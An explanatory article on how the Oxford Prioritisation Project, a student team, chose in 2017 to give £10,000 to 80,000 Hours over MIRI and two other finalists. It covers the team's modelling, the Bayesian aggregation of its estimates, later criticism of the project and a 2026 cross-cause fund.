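# The Oxford Prioritisation Project's 2017 grant to 80,000 Hours and the reasons for it

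## The project and how it settled on four candidates, January to spring 2017

The Oxford Prioritisation Project was a group of student volunteers at the University of Oxford who spent January to May 2017 working out where £10,000 would do the most good. They gave all of it to 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good through their careers. Three other organisations reached the final round, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does technical research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence.

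The project grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its £10,000 grant was small by the movement's standards. The Global Priorities Institute's *GPI Research Agenda* (2019) reports that a single funder, the Open Philanthropy Project, had made more than 500 grants worth over $500 million since 2012. A donor of any size who wants to do the most good has to compare very different problems, such as malaria, factory farming and the risk of human extinction. This is called cause prioritisation, and Greaves and MacAskill (2017), in *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, put it first among three areas of research for academics to take up. According to *Doing Prioritization Better*, an essay on the state of prioritisation work in 2025, most current work compares projects within one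 area, such as global health, rather than comparing the areas themselves. The Oxford students meant to search across all areas.

Tom Sittler directed the project and Jacob Lagerros was its secretary. The money came from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an Oxford charity that supports the effective altruism movement and its local groups. Much of what outsiders know about the group's inner workings comes from Sittler and Lagerros's retrospective of 12 October 2017, *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*. They wrote it about five months after the decision, and it is much blunter than what the project published earlier.

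In January, before the work began, Sittler listed the project's goals. The team would publish detailed reasoning about where to give, which few people in the movement did. The project might identify future researchers for CEA, Open Philanthropy or the charity evaluator GiveWell, and it would train people who planned to "earn to give" by taking well-paid jobs and donating much of their income. It would also give local student groups something to do besides recruiting, and improve the quality of their discussions. The sixth, overarching goal was to learn whether a project like this could work, so that groups elsewhere could copy it. Sittler did not list finding the best use of £10,000 as a goal, because the grant was there to give the team a real decision to make.

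### Considerations and weighing

Sittler had a more specific reason for wanting a real decision. In the review, Sittler and Lagerros distinguish two kinds of argument. A "considerations" argument adds a new fact or line of reasoning that should shift one's view in some direction, other things being equal, and sometimes gives a rough sense of how far. A "weighing" argument assigns explicit sizes to the considerations already raised and reaches an overall view. For example, the possibility that a charity's work may help people not yet born is a consideration, and deciding how many malaria nets that possibility is worth, given everything else one believes, is weighing.

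The two leaders thought the movement produced too many considerations and did too little weighing of them. People enjoy producing considerations because they offer more novelty and require fewer questionable judgements. Weighing them is less comfortable, since anyone can object to the numbers. A grant with a deadline ought to force people to do it, because a list of points for and against is not enough to decide where to send the money. The leaders also hoped that having £10,000 to give would keep members focused on what might improve the allocation rather than on what was fun to discuss.

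Max Dalton advised the project and worked at CEA, where he launched a new grants programme that June (Dalton 2017, *Announcing Effective Altruism Grants*). He read a draft of the review and was not convinced. He argued that people mostly use weighing arguments when choosing between two good options, so the resulting changes of mind are less revolutionary and matter less, whereas a new consideration can send someone to a different field altogether. Dalton held this view tentatively, and it is compatible with the claim that weighing is scarce. It bears on how much the scarcity matters, which depends on how far apart the options are when the weighing starts.

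The hope that a large donation would make the group more disciplined mostly failed. By October, Sittler and Lagerros were substantially less confident that such a donation makes a group more truth-seeking. Having to make a decision did give members a polite excuse to end unhelpful discussions. But they kept deferring to perceived authorities and talking about subjects they liked, even after each had pledged a secret amount of their own money, between £0 and £200, to the eventual winner. The leaders suspected that charitable money was the wrong kind of incentive because members would lose nothing personally by choosing badly.

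### The team and the February ranking

The whole team was meant to search widely and then use some principled method to shortlist the organisations with the highest expected impact, but this plan ran into trouble at recruitment. Applicants sent a CV, a rough estimate of the total length of waterslides in the United States, and a research question with an approach to answering it. Nobody interviewed them. The leaders had expected to know nearly everyone in Oxford interested enough to apply, but many applicants were strangers to them. Sittler and Lagerros found that they had overrated the recruits when they met them, and later suspected that they had filled gaps in vague answers with their own knowledge.

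Some of the unevenness was deliberate. The project had admitted several talented people with little background because it also aimed to produce new researchers, on the assumption that a few weeks of short talks and set reading would bring them up to speed. Sittler and Lagerros judged that this worked for one person at most, and that the others stayed roughly where they had started. The training goal had therefore hindered the allocation.

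A trial run five weeks in gives the best view of what the team believed before the leaders took over. Sittler describes it in *Oxford Prioritisation Project: Version 0*, a post on the project's blog. On 15 February each member submitted a ranking of possible recipients, with any name allowed, and was supposed to defend the top choice in writing and say what would change their mind. Members then had until 19 February to read one another's documents and submit a final ranking. Sittler combined the lists using the Schulze method, a voting rule that picks the candidate who would beat every rival head to head, if there is one, and otherwise follows a further procedure. Leaving a charity off a list counted as placing it below every charity on the list, so an organisation that few members had thought about started well behind.

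Three organisations tied for first place: the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds mosquito nets; MIRI; and the Good Food Institute, which promotes plant-based and cell-grown substitutes for animal products. The result was fragile. Three members had ranked charities without writing a defence, and if one drops their votes, the tie is between MIRI and StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression in Africa through group therapy. The six members who did explain themselves split four ways:

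| First choice | Members who defended it in writing |
|---|---|
| MIRI | Daniel May, Tom Sittler |
| StrongMinds | Konstantin Sietzy, Lovisa Tengberg |
| Against Malaria Foundation | Sindy Li |
| Good Food Institute | Dominik Peters |

None of the six put 80,000 Hours first.

Sittler was bothered less by the split than by the fact that four days of reading had changed nobody's view, although according to the same post Sietzy moved to MIRI for the 19 February ranking and went back to StrongMinds shortly afterwards. MIRI and the Good Food Institute had also ranked high although the full team had hardly discussed them, which Sittler took as a sign that people were copying the most confident members. When members said what would change their minds, they often named evidence that they had good reason to think would never turn up, or that would move them only to another charity in the same field.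 The list of candidates was also partly an accident. The names people happened to propose early shaped everything that followed, and Sittler thought the group was probably ignoring good candidates "for no good reason".

The remedy was to have members work from memory, without the internet or their own earlier writing. They compared their top choice with the highest-ranked organisation on their list from a different field, said what would have reversed the order, and estimated the probability that they were right. Each member then built a very simple numerical model of what their top choice achieved. The leaders later thought that this kind of work got much more out of the team, including beginners, than anything before it.

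### How two people chose four charities

By then, some members had health or family troubles and others had lost interest. Attendance at meetings kept falling until the end of the project, by which time four of the nine members had dropped out. From about the halfway point, the leaders spent most of their effort keeping the group from collapsing completely. They gave up on the team search and picked the four finalists without input from the other members.

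They also changed the criteria, counting the intellectual value of modelling an organisation as well as their hunches about its expected impact. Sittler and Lagerros called the outcome a "highly subjective and under-justified judgement call", but they were satisfied with it because it let a smaller team finish something. *Four quantitative models, aggregation, and final decision*, the project's account from May, gives a milder explanation. It says that a systematic choice "proved too difficult", and that the shortlist came from a mixture of hunches and the value of learning about an organisation and comparing it with the others. These criteria match, but the May passage on the shortlist doesn't mention the dropouts, and a reader could easily take its "we" to mean the team.

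The project then changed the shortlist once more. It decided that the Good Food Institute's impact was too hard to understand and replaced it with Animal Charity Evaluators, which researches and recommends animal charities. Animal Charity Evaluators had itself warned in a 2016 review, *The Good Food Institute*, that the outcome of a donation to the institute was "more speculative" than with its other top charities. The swap is odd, though, because the institute was among the charities that Animal Charity Evaluators recommended, and the value of a recommendation depends on how much good the recommended charity does. Anyone modelling the evaluator has to guess at that too, so the model still involves some of the same difficulty, in an input that people must estimate by judgment.

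80,000 Hours, the eventual winner, also does good indirectly, through what other people go on to do. 80,000 Hours (2017) introduced its podcast as a show about the world's most pressing problems and how listeners could use their careers to solve them. It also published career guides, including one on AI policy and strategy that was mentioned in *MIRI's July 2017 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2017). It measured its success by the number of people who changed their plans because of its advice. By 2019, according to the Global Priorities Institute, it had tracked thousands of significant changes.

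MIRI's output was more abstract. Bensinger (2017), in *June 2017 Newsletter*, announced new research from the institute that included "Cooperative Oracles" and "An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions", which belong to the mathematical theory of how an idealised agent should reason and choose. The institute was also changing course while the students were assessing it. MIRI's *May 2017 Newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to a strategy update with revised AI forecasts and research priorities, and advertised for software engineers. Open Philanthropy, a professional funder, recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI despite "strong reservations" about its research, and explained its reasons at length because it and others had struggled with the assessment. MIRI was therefore a hard case for a student team that wanted to estimate the good done per pound, which may be part of why it appealed to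 leaders who wanted instructive models.

The fourth finalist was probably StrongMinds. Sittler and Lagerros do not name the fourth charity in their review, and the *EA Newsletter* of 2 June 2017 mentions only "four remaining charities". But StrongMinds had two of the six written endorsements in February, and the students later asked the person who had built a cost-effectiveness model of it for a newer version and the sources of its inputs. If StrongMinds was the fourth finalist, the Against Malaria Foundation, joint first in February, did not make the final four.

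The models could therefore rank only the four organisations already shortlisted by judgment, so a better fifth charity could not have won. A place on the shortlist is also weak evidence that the leaders thought an organisation among the four best, because one of the two tests was how instructive it would be to model. Dalton's doubt applies here with some force. Careful weighing could have made the most difference in narrowing every organisation in every field down to four, but two people did this largely on hunches. The explicit weighing came afterwards, among candidates that at least one of them already thought worth the effort.

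The project's one outside check was that Owen Cotton-Barratt, whom Kumar (2016) listed as CEA's director of research in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, could veto the final grant. Sittler and Lagerros describe the veto as protection against the money going to an obviously poor organisation if the project went badly wrong, and add that Cotton-Barratt said he would have been reluctant to use it. The veto did not affect which respectable charities reached the shortlist or which of them won. One team member recalled feeling a constant "safety net" from knowing that the money would almost certainly go somewhere good. That feeling may help to explain why a real £10,000 did so little to make the debate more rigorous.

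## The May 2017 decision: 80,000 Hours over MIRI and two others

After the two leaders picked the finalists, the now smaller team spent the project's last few weeks building a quantitative model of each one. Each model multiplied and added explicit estimates to calculate the expected good done per pound given to the organisation. According to Sittler and Lagerros, the four models led to the final decision to give 80,000 Hours the whole £10,000.

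Sittler also wanted the team to make the real decision by consensus. The February vote had only combined rankings, so nobody had to say how much better their first choice was than their second. To reach a consensus, members who favoured charities in different fields would have to agree on the numbers, or at least on which numbers they disagreed about.

### What the models measured

80,000 Hours scored each plan change it counted by its likely impact. In a typical change scored 1, a person credited the charity with their decision to take the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away at least a tenth of one's income, and was expected to donate about as much as the average person who takes it. The charity gave a score of 10 to a change it considered as valuable as ten of those.

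The students used this scale in their model. They counted one point as equal in value to one pledge, and valued a pledge using Giving What We Can's own estimate of the donations that result. That estimate already included deductions for money people would have given anyway, people who abandon the pledge, and the delay before the money arrives. On these figures, a change scored 10 was worth more than $500,000.

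Public figures on the charity's costs show why such a model could favour it so strongly. *Has 80,000 Hours justified its costs?* (80,000 Hours, 2016) reported just over 1,500 points' worth of plan changes for about £700,000 of spending up to November 2016, or about £470 (roughly $600) a point. If a point is worth more than $50,000 in donations, each dollar spent produced more than $80 for other charities. This is a rough check, not the project's own result. The £700,000 understates the true cost because volunteers and interns did some of the 28 person-years of work behind those changes, but even if the true cost was double, the ratio would still be above 40.

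A ratio like this compares 80,000 Hours with the charities that pledgers support, but not with MIRI, which does not raise money for other charities and has no count of changed plans. In MIRI's June 2017 newsletter, Bensinger described the project's model as one of MIRI's work "as an existential risk intervention". An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. Estimates of this type usually multiply the value of the future by the small change in the odds of survival that a donation might produce, and nobody can look up either number.

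Changing just one such input can reverse a recommendation. Another model for choosing between causes, built by a different donor, favoured the Good Food Institute. One of its inputs had a 90th percentile of 2 billion, meaning the donor saw a one-in-ten chance that the true figure was higher. The donor could also have defended a 90th percentile of 200 billion, to allow for future generations having more control over the beings they create, and that change alone moved the recommendation away from the Good Food Institute.

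### Combining the estimates

The project put the four estimates through an aggregation model with a Bayesian prior. A prior is what one believes about an organisation's effectiveness before seeing the estimate for it. The essay *On priors*, part of a series on quantitative models for choosing causes, describes the general method. One starts from a belief about how effective interventions tend to be, then adjusts the naive estimate towards that belief, with a larger adjustment when the evidence behind the estimate is weaker.

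GiveWell uses a version of the same argument to explain why it puts less weight on explicit cost-effectiveness calculations than some other people do. Without strong evidence of impact, it assumes that a charity falls far short of what it promises donors. On that view, a very high estimate for an untested charity is more likely to result from a mistake in the estimate than from the charity being exceptionally effective.

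The arithmetic is easiest on a logarithmic scale, where each step of 1 means a factor of ten. What follows is an illustration and not the project's calculation. Suppose that charities' true effectiveness varies around a typical value with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two thirds of them lie within a factor of three of it. Suppose also that the models are rough, with an error of 1, so that an estimate is often wrong by a factor of ten. The weight that an estimate deserves is the variance of the prior divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error:

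0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2

If two charities' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, they are 2 apart on this scale. After the adjustment they are 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 apart, which is a factor of about 2.5. With better models, or with a belief that charities differ more widely to begin with, more of the gap survives:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Error in each estimate | Weight on the estimate | What a hundredfold gap becomes |
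|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10-fold |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 10-fold |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 40-fold |

A hundredfold gap is realistic for this case. In the discussion under Sittler and Lagerros's review, a team member wrote that the models' cost-effectiveness estimates for the four options differed by two orders of magnitude. The member gave this as a reason why the choice among respectable charities still mattered, but did not say which organisations had the highest and lowest estimates or whether the figure came before or after any adjustment. The gap between the best and worst of the four is also little guide to the gap between the best two. If the four estimates were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each would be a little under five times the next. If those were unadjusted figures, the rough-model case in the first row of the table would leave the winner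 only about a third better than the runner-up.

The adjustment narrows the gaps between charities but keeps their order if their models are equally rough. Unequal errors can reverse the order. Suppose charity A's estimate is ten times the typical value, with an error of 0.5, and charity B's is a hundred times the typical value, with an error of 1. With the narrower prior, A's median becomes 3.2 times the typical value and B's becomes 2.5 times, so A ranks higher. Their expected values, which also reflect B's better chance of being extraordinary, are almost level, at 4.4 times the typical value for A and 4.3 for B. If the builder of A's model was overconfident and its error is really 1, A's median falls to 1.6 times the typical value, well below B's.

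The team member who wrote up the 80,000 Hours model observed that the aggregation seemed to favour lower-risk, lower-return work such as global health over high-risk, high-return work, probably because of the prior. MIRI did only high-risk, high-return work, whereas 80,000 Hours also moved some people towards global health. The team member therefore thought 80,000 Hours would probably still beat MIRI if the model properly represented the variety of its plan changes, but described this argument as handwaving and agreed that the team should have modelled the point.

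The 80,000 Hours model gave a plan change the same average value and the same spread as a pledge. But pledges are fairly predictable and careers much less so, and the model should have reflected that difference. According to 80,000 Hours, most of the changes it scored at 10 were in existential risk or in organisations that support other charities. A good part of the impact the project credited to 80,000 Hours was therefore as speculative as MIRI's research, but the model treated it as being as predictable as donations. When the range around an estimate is too narrow, the estimate gets too much weight against the prior.

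A better model would not necessarily have put MIRI first. Widening the range would have lowered the weight on the 80,000 Hours estimate, but the average might also have needed to rise. 80,000 Hours believed that money for existential risk and for support organisations did at least five times as much good as money for malaria nets. Someone who shares that belief should value the charity's top-scoring plan changes more highly than the pledge figure implies, and should value MIRI more highly too. The ranking then depends on whether £10,000 buys more useful work on existential risk by paying for MIRI's researchers or by persuading other people to enter the field, a comparison that is obscured when plan changes are valued as pledges.

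### Who set the numbers

The team settled the final inputs in a single session of about six hours. Lagerros later called it one of the project's most productive sessions, and thought it plausible that it had done as much to guide the decision, and been as productive intellectually, as the first few weeks combined. This is one organiser's impression of his own project, though it fits with his and Sittler's low opinion of those early weeks.

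Sittler and Lagerros credited two habits with improving the discussion. Members set a strict time limit, such as the end of a meeting, and asked which model input each disagreement would change. For example, two members who disagree about whether research on advanced AI is premature could argue for weeks. If they have to say which input would change, and by how much, they may find that their figures are close or that either figure gives the same ranking. The group can then spend its time on an input that matters more.

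This was an improvement on February, when members had mostly avoided one another's subjects. The leaders had worried beforehand that people would arrive with "pet charities" and defend them against all evidence, but members turned out to have something closer to "pet areas". They kept researching the fields they already knew and were very reluctant to resolve the disagreements that their different choices of field implied. Each seemed to be looking only for interventions better than some benchmark, and their benchmarks differed. Comparing four organisations from different fields with one another makes it harder to keep using separate benchmarks.

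However, making inputs explicit does not make the people who choose them independent. Members still deferred to people they saw as authorities, and the leaders gave deference to Sittler's current ranking of the candidates as an example. After the February vote, Sittler had planned to counter this by presenting the most compelling reasons against his own current view, encouraging people who challenged the more confident members, and questioning any claim that looked like deference presented as a person's own thinking. In October, he and Lagerros still considered deference a bigger problem than pet charities had been.

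The inputs warrant less confidence if the people estimating them deferred to one another. The average of five people's separate guesses at a number tends to be better than a typical guess. But if four of them have adjusted their guesses towards the fifth person's, the group has little more information than that one person had, even though the agreement looks reassuring.

It is harder to tell which way deference pushed the result. Sittler had ranked MIRI first in February, and if members had simply copied that ranking, MIRI would have gained. But the group kept a regularly updated spreadsheet of rankings, and the leaders complained about deference to whatever Sittler's ranking was at the time. In February nobody had argued for 80,000 Hours in writing, so opinion clearly moved before May. Members may each have changed their minds because of the models, or Sittler may have done so and the others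 followed him. In the second case the models would still have influenced the result, but with less independent agreement among members than there appeared to be.

### What others thought of the two organisations

The students could also look at what more experienced donors were doing. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who held the veto over their grant, had explained his own donation in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*. He had previously thought the urgent task was to build an academic field around AI safety that would attract many researchers, and MIRI's work seemed to him far from ideal for that. He had thought its abstract research could wait, though it might eventually be important.

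By the time Cotton-Barratt wrote, other people were building the field. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had set out a research agenda that a much broader community could take up. The Future of Life Institute had made a round of grants, Open Philanthropy had given more than $5 million to establish a Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI were assembling teams of safety researchers. Cotton-Barratt expected this growth to continue. MIRI's inability to build the field itself was therefore a weaker objection than before, and its less fashionable work looked better by comparison. His argument for giving MIRI additional money depended on what others were already funding, and did not require MIRI to be the most important group in the field.

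Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that the growth of the field could also count against MIRI, because if large sums were already arriving in AI safety, the next pound might do more good elsewhere. He thought research on how to set priorities was extremely important, and would consider giving to the Centre for Effective Altruism to support it instead. Another concern was that a researcher whom MIRI hired to work on a poor agenda might otherwise have worked on a better part of the same problem. Cotton-Barratt answered that MIRI's researchers often had a different background from the one that machine-learning work requires, so they were not obviously being drawn away from it. He also argued that a shortage of solid research agendas was holding the field back and that MIRI might be well placed to write them.

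Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI is mixed evidence of MIRI's value. Open Philanthropy had far more time and expertise than the students, and it gave MIRI half a million dollars despite reservations about the research. In 2017 the head of its technical AI safety programme published an assessment of one strand of that research, on designing highly reliable agents, but did not consider the assessment final. A student team was unlikely to estimate the value of this work precisely in a few weeks. A wide margin of error on the MIRI estimate was therefore honest, and combined with a sceptical prior it lowers MIRI's score.

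80,000 Hours itself made most of the published case for funding it. In its appeal to donors, *Why donate to 80,000 Hours*, it conceded that its evidence of impact was less robust than some other organisations', but argued that on balance it was among the best funding opportunities in the effective altruism community. It also reported plan changes worth an average of 130 points a month over the previous three months. At that rate, it would match its entire total up to late 2016 in under a year. Before using the old cost per point to predict the effect of new donations, a donor would need to know whether the charity had become much more productive or better at finding and recording changes.

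80,000 Hours also described itself as already "profitable", meaning that each year's impact justified that year's costs even if it never grew. That claim concerns the average return on all its past spending, which is only a rough guide for a donor who needs to know what the charity would do with another £10,000.

The difference became more important as the project was ending, when Open Philanthropy announced a $1.125 million grant to 80,000 Hours. The students' £10,000 was worth about $13,000 at the time, a little over 1% of that sum. The large grant partly supported their choice, because a professional funder had independently judged the charity worth funding on a scale that could pay for expansion. But it also meant that 80,000 Hours could probably afford its most valuable plans already, and that the students' money would go to a lower priority. If Open Philanthropy set the size of its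 grants by what the charity still needed, a gift from someone else might also lead it to give slightly less next time. The £10,000 would then in effect free the same amount for whatever Open Philanthropy funded instead.

MIRI was in a similar position on a smaller scale. Its 2016 fundraiser brought in $589,248 from 251 donors, $160,000 short of the target, though later donations made up the difference. MIRI still said it was fairly short of money and that donations that winter would have an especially large effect on its hiring plans for 2017 and 2018. The students' grant would have equaled about 2% of the amount raised in that fundraiser.

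80,000 Hours was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had provided the £10,000. Nothing in the leaders' account suggests that the centre steered the decision. But the centre could have given the money to 80,000 Hours without a student project, whereas a grant to MIRI would have sent it outside the organisation.

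## How readers and the organisers judged the grant, June 2017 to 2026

At most ten people came to hear the project announce its final decision. Sittler and Lagerros took the turnout as a sign that Oxford's effective altruists were largely indifferent. They had hoped that other students would argue about the technical details and start projects of their own, but neither happened.

The wider movement paid little more attention. The Effective Altruism Newsletter sent to 41,477 subscribers on 2 June 2017 contained one sentence about the project, which omitted the grant's recipient, although the same issue reported Open Philanthropy's much larger grant to 80,000 Hours. Two weeks later Bensinger gave MIRI's readers a one-line link to the project's model of MIRI, but did not mention that the students had chosen another charity.

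In February Sittler had moved all discussion of the project's posts to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, because comments had been scattered across separate documents. The team eventually published 38 posts, which drew fewer comments than the leaders expected. The leaders believed few people had read the models.

Some readers of the October review tried to explain the muted response. Michael Plant, a philosopher who had applied unsuccessfully to join the team, suggested that the work fell into a "research no-man's land", too detailed for most students and perhaps not deep enough for professional researchers. He also thought the application process had put off the people most interested in the research, since they had probably applied and many had lost interest when they were rejected. Another reader said that writing a useful comment on one post could take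 a whole evening, for little reward. This reader had found the early posts "fine but not terribly interesting" and largely stopped reading until the models appeared. The muted response is weak evidence about the choice of 80,000 Hours, because few people had studied the reasoning closely enough to approve or object.

The leaders still hoped the models would bring small benefits over a long period as people came across them. Forum users linked to Sittler and Lagerros's review in 2021 and 2022, in discussions of a grant fund, of people switching between causes and of problems in community building. But the review was the leaders' account of what went wrong, so these links don't show that anyone used the models.

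### Objections to the choice and to the hours

One reader had hoped for "something more radical" than a grant to 80,000 Hours, and proposed that any future project rule out from the start every charity the movement already considered mainstream. The reader admitted that this rule was vague, but argued that it would push members towards new research and let them question accepted views about the best charities without risking looking stupid.

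The proposal addresses a real weakness in the project, because members who tend to defer to authorities would find it harder to do so if the authorities' favourites were excluded. But the students had already struggled to search widely, and the leaders recommended that a future team narrow its search, preferably by starting from a fixed shortlist of organisations in different fields, or otherwise by staying within one small field such as biosecurity.

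An organiser of a student class at Berkeley described a similar problem under the review. The class had set aside roughly $5,000 for a final project and encouraged students to propose unusual ideas, but the task was too open-ended for them to make progress. They wrote proposals because the course required them, nobody carried one out, and the group spent the money on its running costs in later semesters.

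On LessWrong, a discussion site where the leaders also posted the review, another reader objected to how much time the project had taken. Sittler estimated that he had spent about 500 focused hours and at least 200 less focused ones, and Lagerros estimated his own time at 100 hours. The reader thought it "somewhat crazy" to spend 800 hours deciding where to give £10,000, when the two leaders could have taken paid jobs, added their wages to the grant and given the larger sum to any reasonably effective charity.

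The reader first assumed that even the minimum wage would bring in more than £10,000. Someone else doubted this, and the reader corrected the figure:

800 hours × £7.50 = £6,000

To match the grant, the leaders would have needed £10,000 / 800 = £12.50 an hour, which the reader thought well within their abilities.

A member of the project team partly agreed in a reply. The member wrote that the grant was too small for the effort, that 800 hours was an underestimate because it counted only the two leaders' time, and that the time could have gone to something more productive than minimum-wage work. But the member disagreed that almost any charity would have been a good enough choice, because the models' estimates varied a hundredfold.

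The two positions can be compared by working out how much good the grant had to do to justify the time spent. If that time is valued at the minimum wage, ignoring tax, the alternative was to give £16,000 without doing the research. Judged only by the donation, the project was worth the time if the students' choice did more than 1.6 times as much good per pound as the charity that would otherwise have received the money. At £12.50 an hour, the threshold is 2. If the other members together put in another 400 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, the threshold rises to 1.9 at the minimum wage and 2.5 at £12.50 an hour.

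A hundredfold spread would easily exceed any of these thresholds if the money would otherwise have gone to the worst of the four charities, but CEA, the funder, would presumably have chosen with some care. The students therefore had to do at least 1.6 times as much good with the £10,000 as CEA would have done, and the leaders never claimed that they did. On the donation alone, the LessWrong reader has the stronger argument.

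Two other replies rejected that basis for judging the project. One said that the critic had missed "the spirit of the exercise", and the other pointed out that the project's listed goals were mostly about community and personal development. That fairly describes what Sittler set out to do in January, but it is less useful as a defence of the results, because the leaders judged that they had failed to raise the level of discussion among local students or to train future donors. They had initially thought that about three members might take well-paid jobs in order to donate, but by the end they thought that only one was more likely than not to do so.

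### The leaders' own verdict

Sittler and Lagerros considered the quantitative models their main intellectual contribution. They thought the models moderately useful but also called them "extremely speculative". They advised anyone repeating the project to start modelling on the first day with a small, experienced team, and to finish within a month or run the whole project as a one-week retreat.

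The project's leaders thought that the £10,000 had cost CEA little in real terms, because the recipient had always been unlikely to be several times less effective than whatever CEA would otherwise have funded. CEA also paid about £500 for refreshments and the final event. The leaders tentatively guessed that, among CEA's staff, Max Dalton had spent about 15 hours on the project and Owen Cotton-Barratt under five. But if the money would have done about as much good without the students, their research added little to the value of the donation, and the case for the project has to rest on what people learned.

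The leaders also thought that a grant of £1,000 to £2,000 might have achieved nearly all the same benefits. People they consulted disagreed, and those more closely involved were more likely to think a small grant would do. There was somewhat more agreement that £5,000 would have been enough. One forum reader, who had considered joining, thought even £10,000 "too small to bother with". That reader agreed a smaller grant would have brought most of the benefits the leaders saw, but thought only a much larger one would have made the project look serious. The leaders' tentative advice was to accept £10,000 if a funder offered it, tell the funder that the amount made little difference, and consider going ahead with less.

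Their estimates of what people gained were modest. Sittler gave one team member a 15% chance of going into prioritisation research and, if that happened, a 30% chance that the project would have been the cause. Together, these imply a 4.5% chance that the project produced a researcher. The two leaders guessed that their own learning accounted for between a quarter and three quarters of the project's value. They had limited evidence about everyone else because only three of seven team members answered the survey at the end.

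Sittler guessed, with low confidence, that the project had done slightly more harm than good. Without it, he would have been happier and less stressed for more than six months, with more time for his studies. He would probably also have thought about where to give on his own and published some of the results. He expected to choose his career partly for the good it would do, so damage to his studies or wellbeing could also affect other people. He had, however, learned a lot about managing a team and about his own strengths and weaknesses. He would probably have declined to do it again.

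He was slightly more confident that the project was worse than building models informally with two or three close friends, though he accepted that he could not have known at the time how good that option was. He could also imagine the project proving worthwhile if its lessons improved a major career decision, if the one promising team member became a researcher, or if another group copied the idea and did far better.

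Several readers thought this verdict too harsh. Plant compared the project to "hits-based" giving, in which donors back ventures that will probably fail but could do a great deal of good, and thought the leaders' main mistake was expecting too much of a part-time student group. Another reader argued that starting the project could have been right given the information available in January, even if it turned out badly. A third thought that running a real team to a deadline had taught Sittler things many people learn much later, if at all, and that the time had probably been well spent.

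Only the last of these contradicts Sittler directly. He was making a narrower comparison, between what happened and what would probably have happened otherwise, and an experiment can be worth trying even if it leaves the person who ran it worse off. Sittler knew far more than his readers about what he had lost by running the project, though its lessons may later have proved more valuable than he could tell in October 2017.

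### What has happened since

80,000 Hours and MIRI both soon had much larger sums to spend. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant to 80,000 Hours and expected it to pay for several new staff, higher salaries and more marketing. Later that year Open Philanthropy also recommended $3.75 million for MIRI, about 300 times the students' grant.

80,000 Hours has since said that its priority is reducing existential risks, because it considers them the most pressing, though it says it might change its mind. This brings it closer to MIRI's concerns and further from the students' model, which valued its work as donations to charities in general. MIRI's website now advertises a film, *The AI Doc*, and lists a page called "The Problem" ahead of its research, which suggests that MIRI cares more about persuading the public than it did in 2017.

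None of this can show whether the students chose well. Even if 80,000 Hours has done a great deal of good since 2017, almost all of it would have happened without their £10,000, and nobody can identify the part that depended on the grant. The charity has trouble answering even the simpler question of what career changes it causes. Koehler, a member of its staff, wrote that it was hard to tell what people would have done without its advice, so its estimates were "only very rough". Koehler also reported that the charity's impact per staff member had probably continued to show diminishing returns, although it still seemed cost-effective. Its average results are therefore a rough guide at best to the grant's effect.

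MIRI's effect is even harder to observe, because people can see only whether the catastrophe it works to prevent happens, not what would have happened without MIRI. Even a clear success or failure at either organisation would not show whether the students had judged the odds sensibly in May 2017.

Others have kept trying to compare causes with explicit models. In 2026 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the effective altruism movement, launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donors' money among existing funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. It argues for modelling much as Sittler argued for weighing. People who compare causes in their heads, it says, rely on whatever considerations come to mind, whereas a model shows how much each assumption changes the result. Rethink Priorities estimated that only 2% of the movement's prioritisation effort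 in 2025 went into comparing specific projects across causes.

For each fund, the researchers estimate how much good an extra dollar does and how quickly that falls as more money arrives. They make separate estimates for six time periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and for eight attitudes to risk. They then score the funds under 14 "worldviews", each a set of moral and factual commitments with its own approach to risk. They combine the results using nine methods, with more weight on the worldviews they find more credible.

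The students gave all the money to one winner, whereas the Cross-Cause Fund divides its money, so changing one number may only alter the shares. Scale explains part of the difference. The Fund's recommended split assumes a budget of $200 million, which is enough for returns to fall noticeably as a fund grows. A £10,000 gift hardly affects the value of the next pound, so it is more reasonable to give it all to the best candidate.

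The model still depends heavily on judgment. It cuts the estimated value of work outside AI by 40%, because advances in AI might make that work irrelevant. Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, said he reached the figure by informally asking several people and adding his own judgment. He added that raising it to 90% gave AI projects little extra money, because attitudes to risk, diminishing returns and the method of combining worldviews also shape the result. The weight on the distant future matters more, because any weight meaningfully above zero on effects more than 500 years away greatly raises the scores of funds that try to prevent human extinction. To limit this, the model gives 30% of the total weight to five worldviews, out of 14, that exclude effects more than a century away.

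One commenter objected that a project with perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions had a research team in which half had been strong advocates for animal welfare and none seemed to have a special interest in global health. The commenter based this description of the team on a ranking of the researchers' interests by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Davis answered that the people listed were not the main contributors, that the project's leader had started out in global health research, and that the organisation's global health staff had commented on the assumptions. He said that no organisation in the movement was free of bias, which was why Rethink Priorities published its assumptions, and he asked critics to name the inputs they thought wrong.

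The commenter replied that the team's make-up was a fair subject in its own right. A reader who suspects, for example, that the model values chickens too highly can change the published number and see what happens, but published numbers help less with options that the researchers left out. Plant, by then director of the Happier Lives Institute, a charity that compares interventions by their effect on happiness, admired the project but complained that it left out his institute's fund, and admitted some self-interest in saying so. Davis wished that other groups would build similar models so that people could compare their choices, but accepted that for now Rethink Priorities was largely alone in this work.
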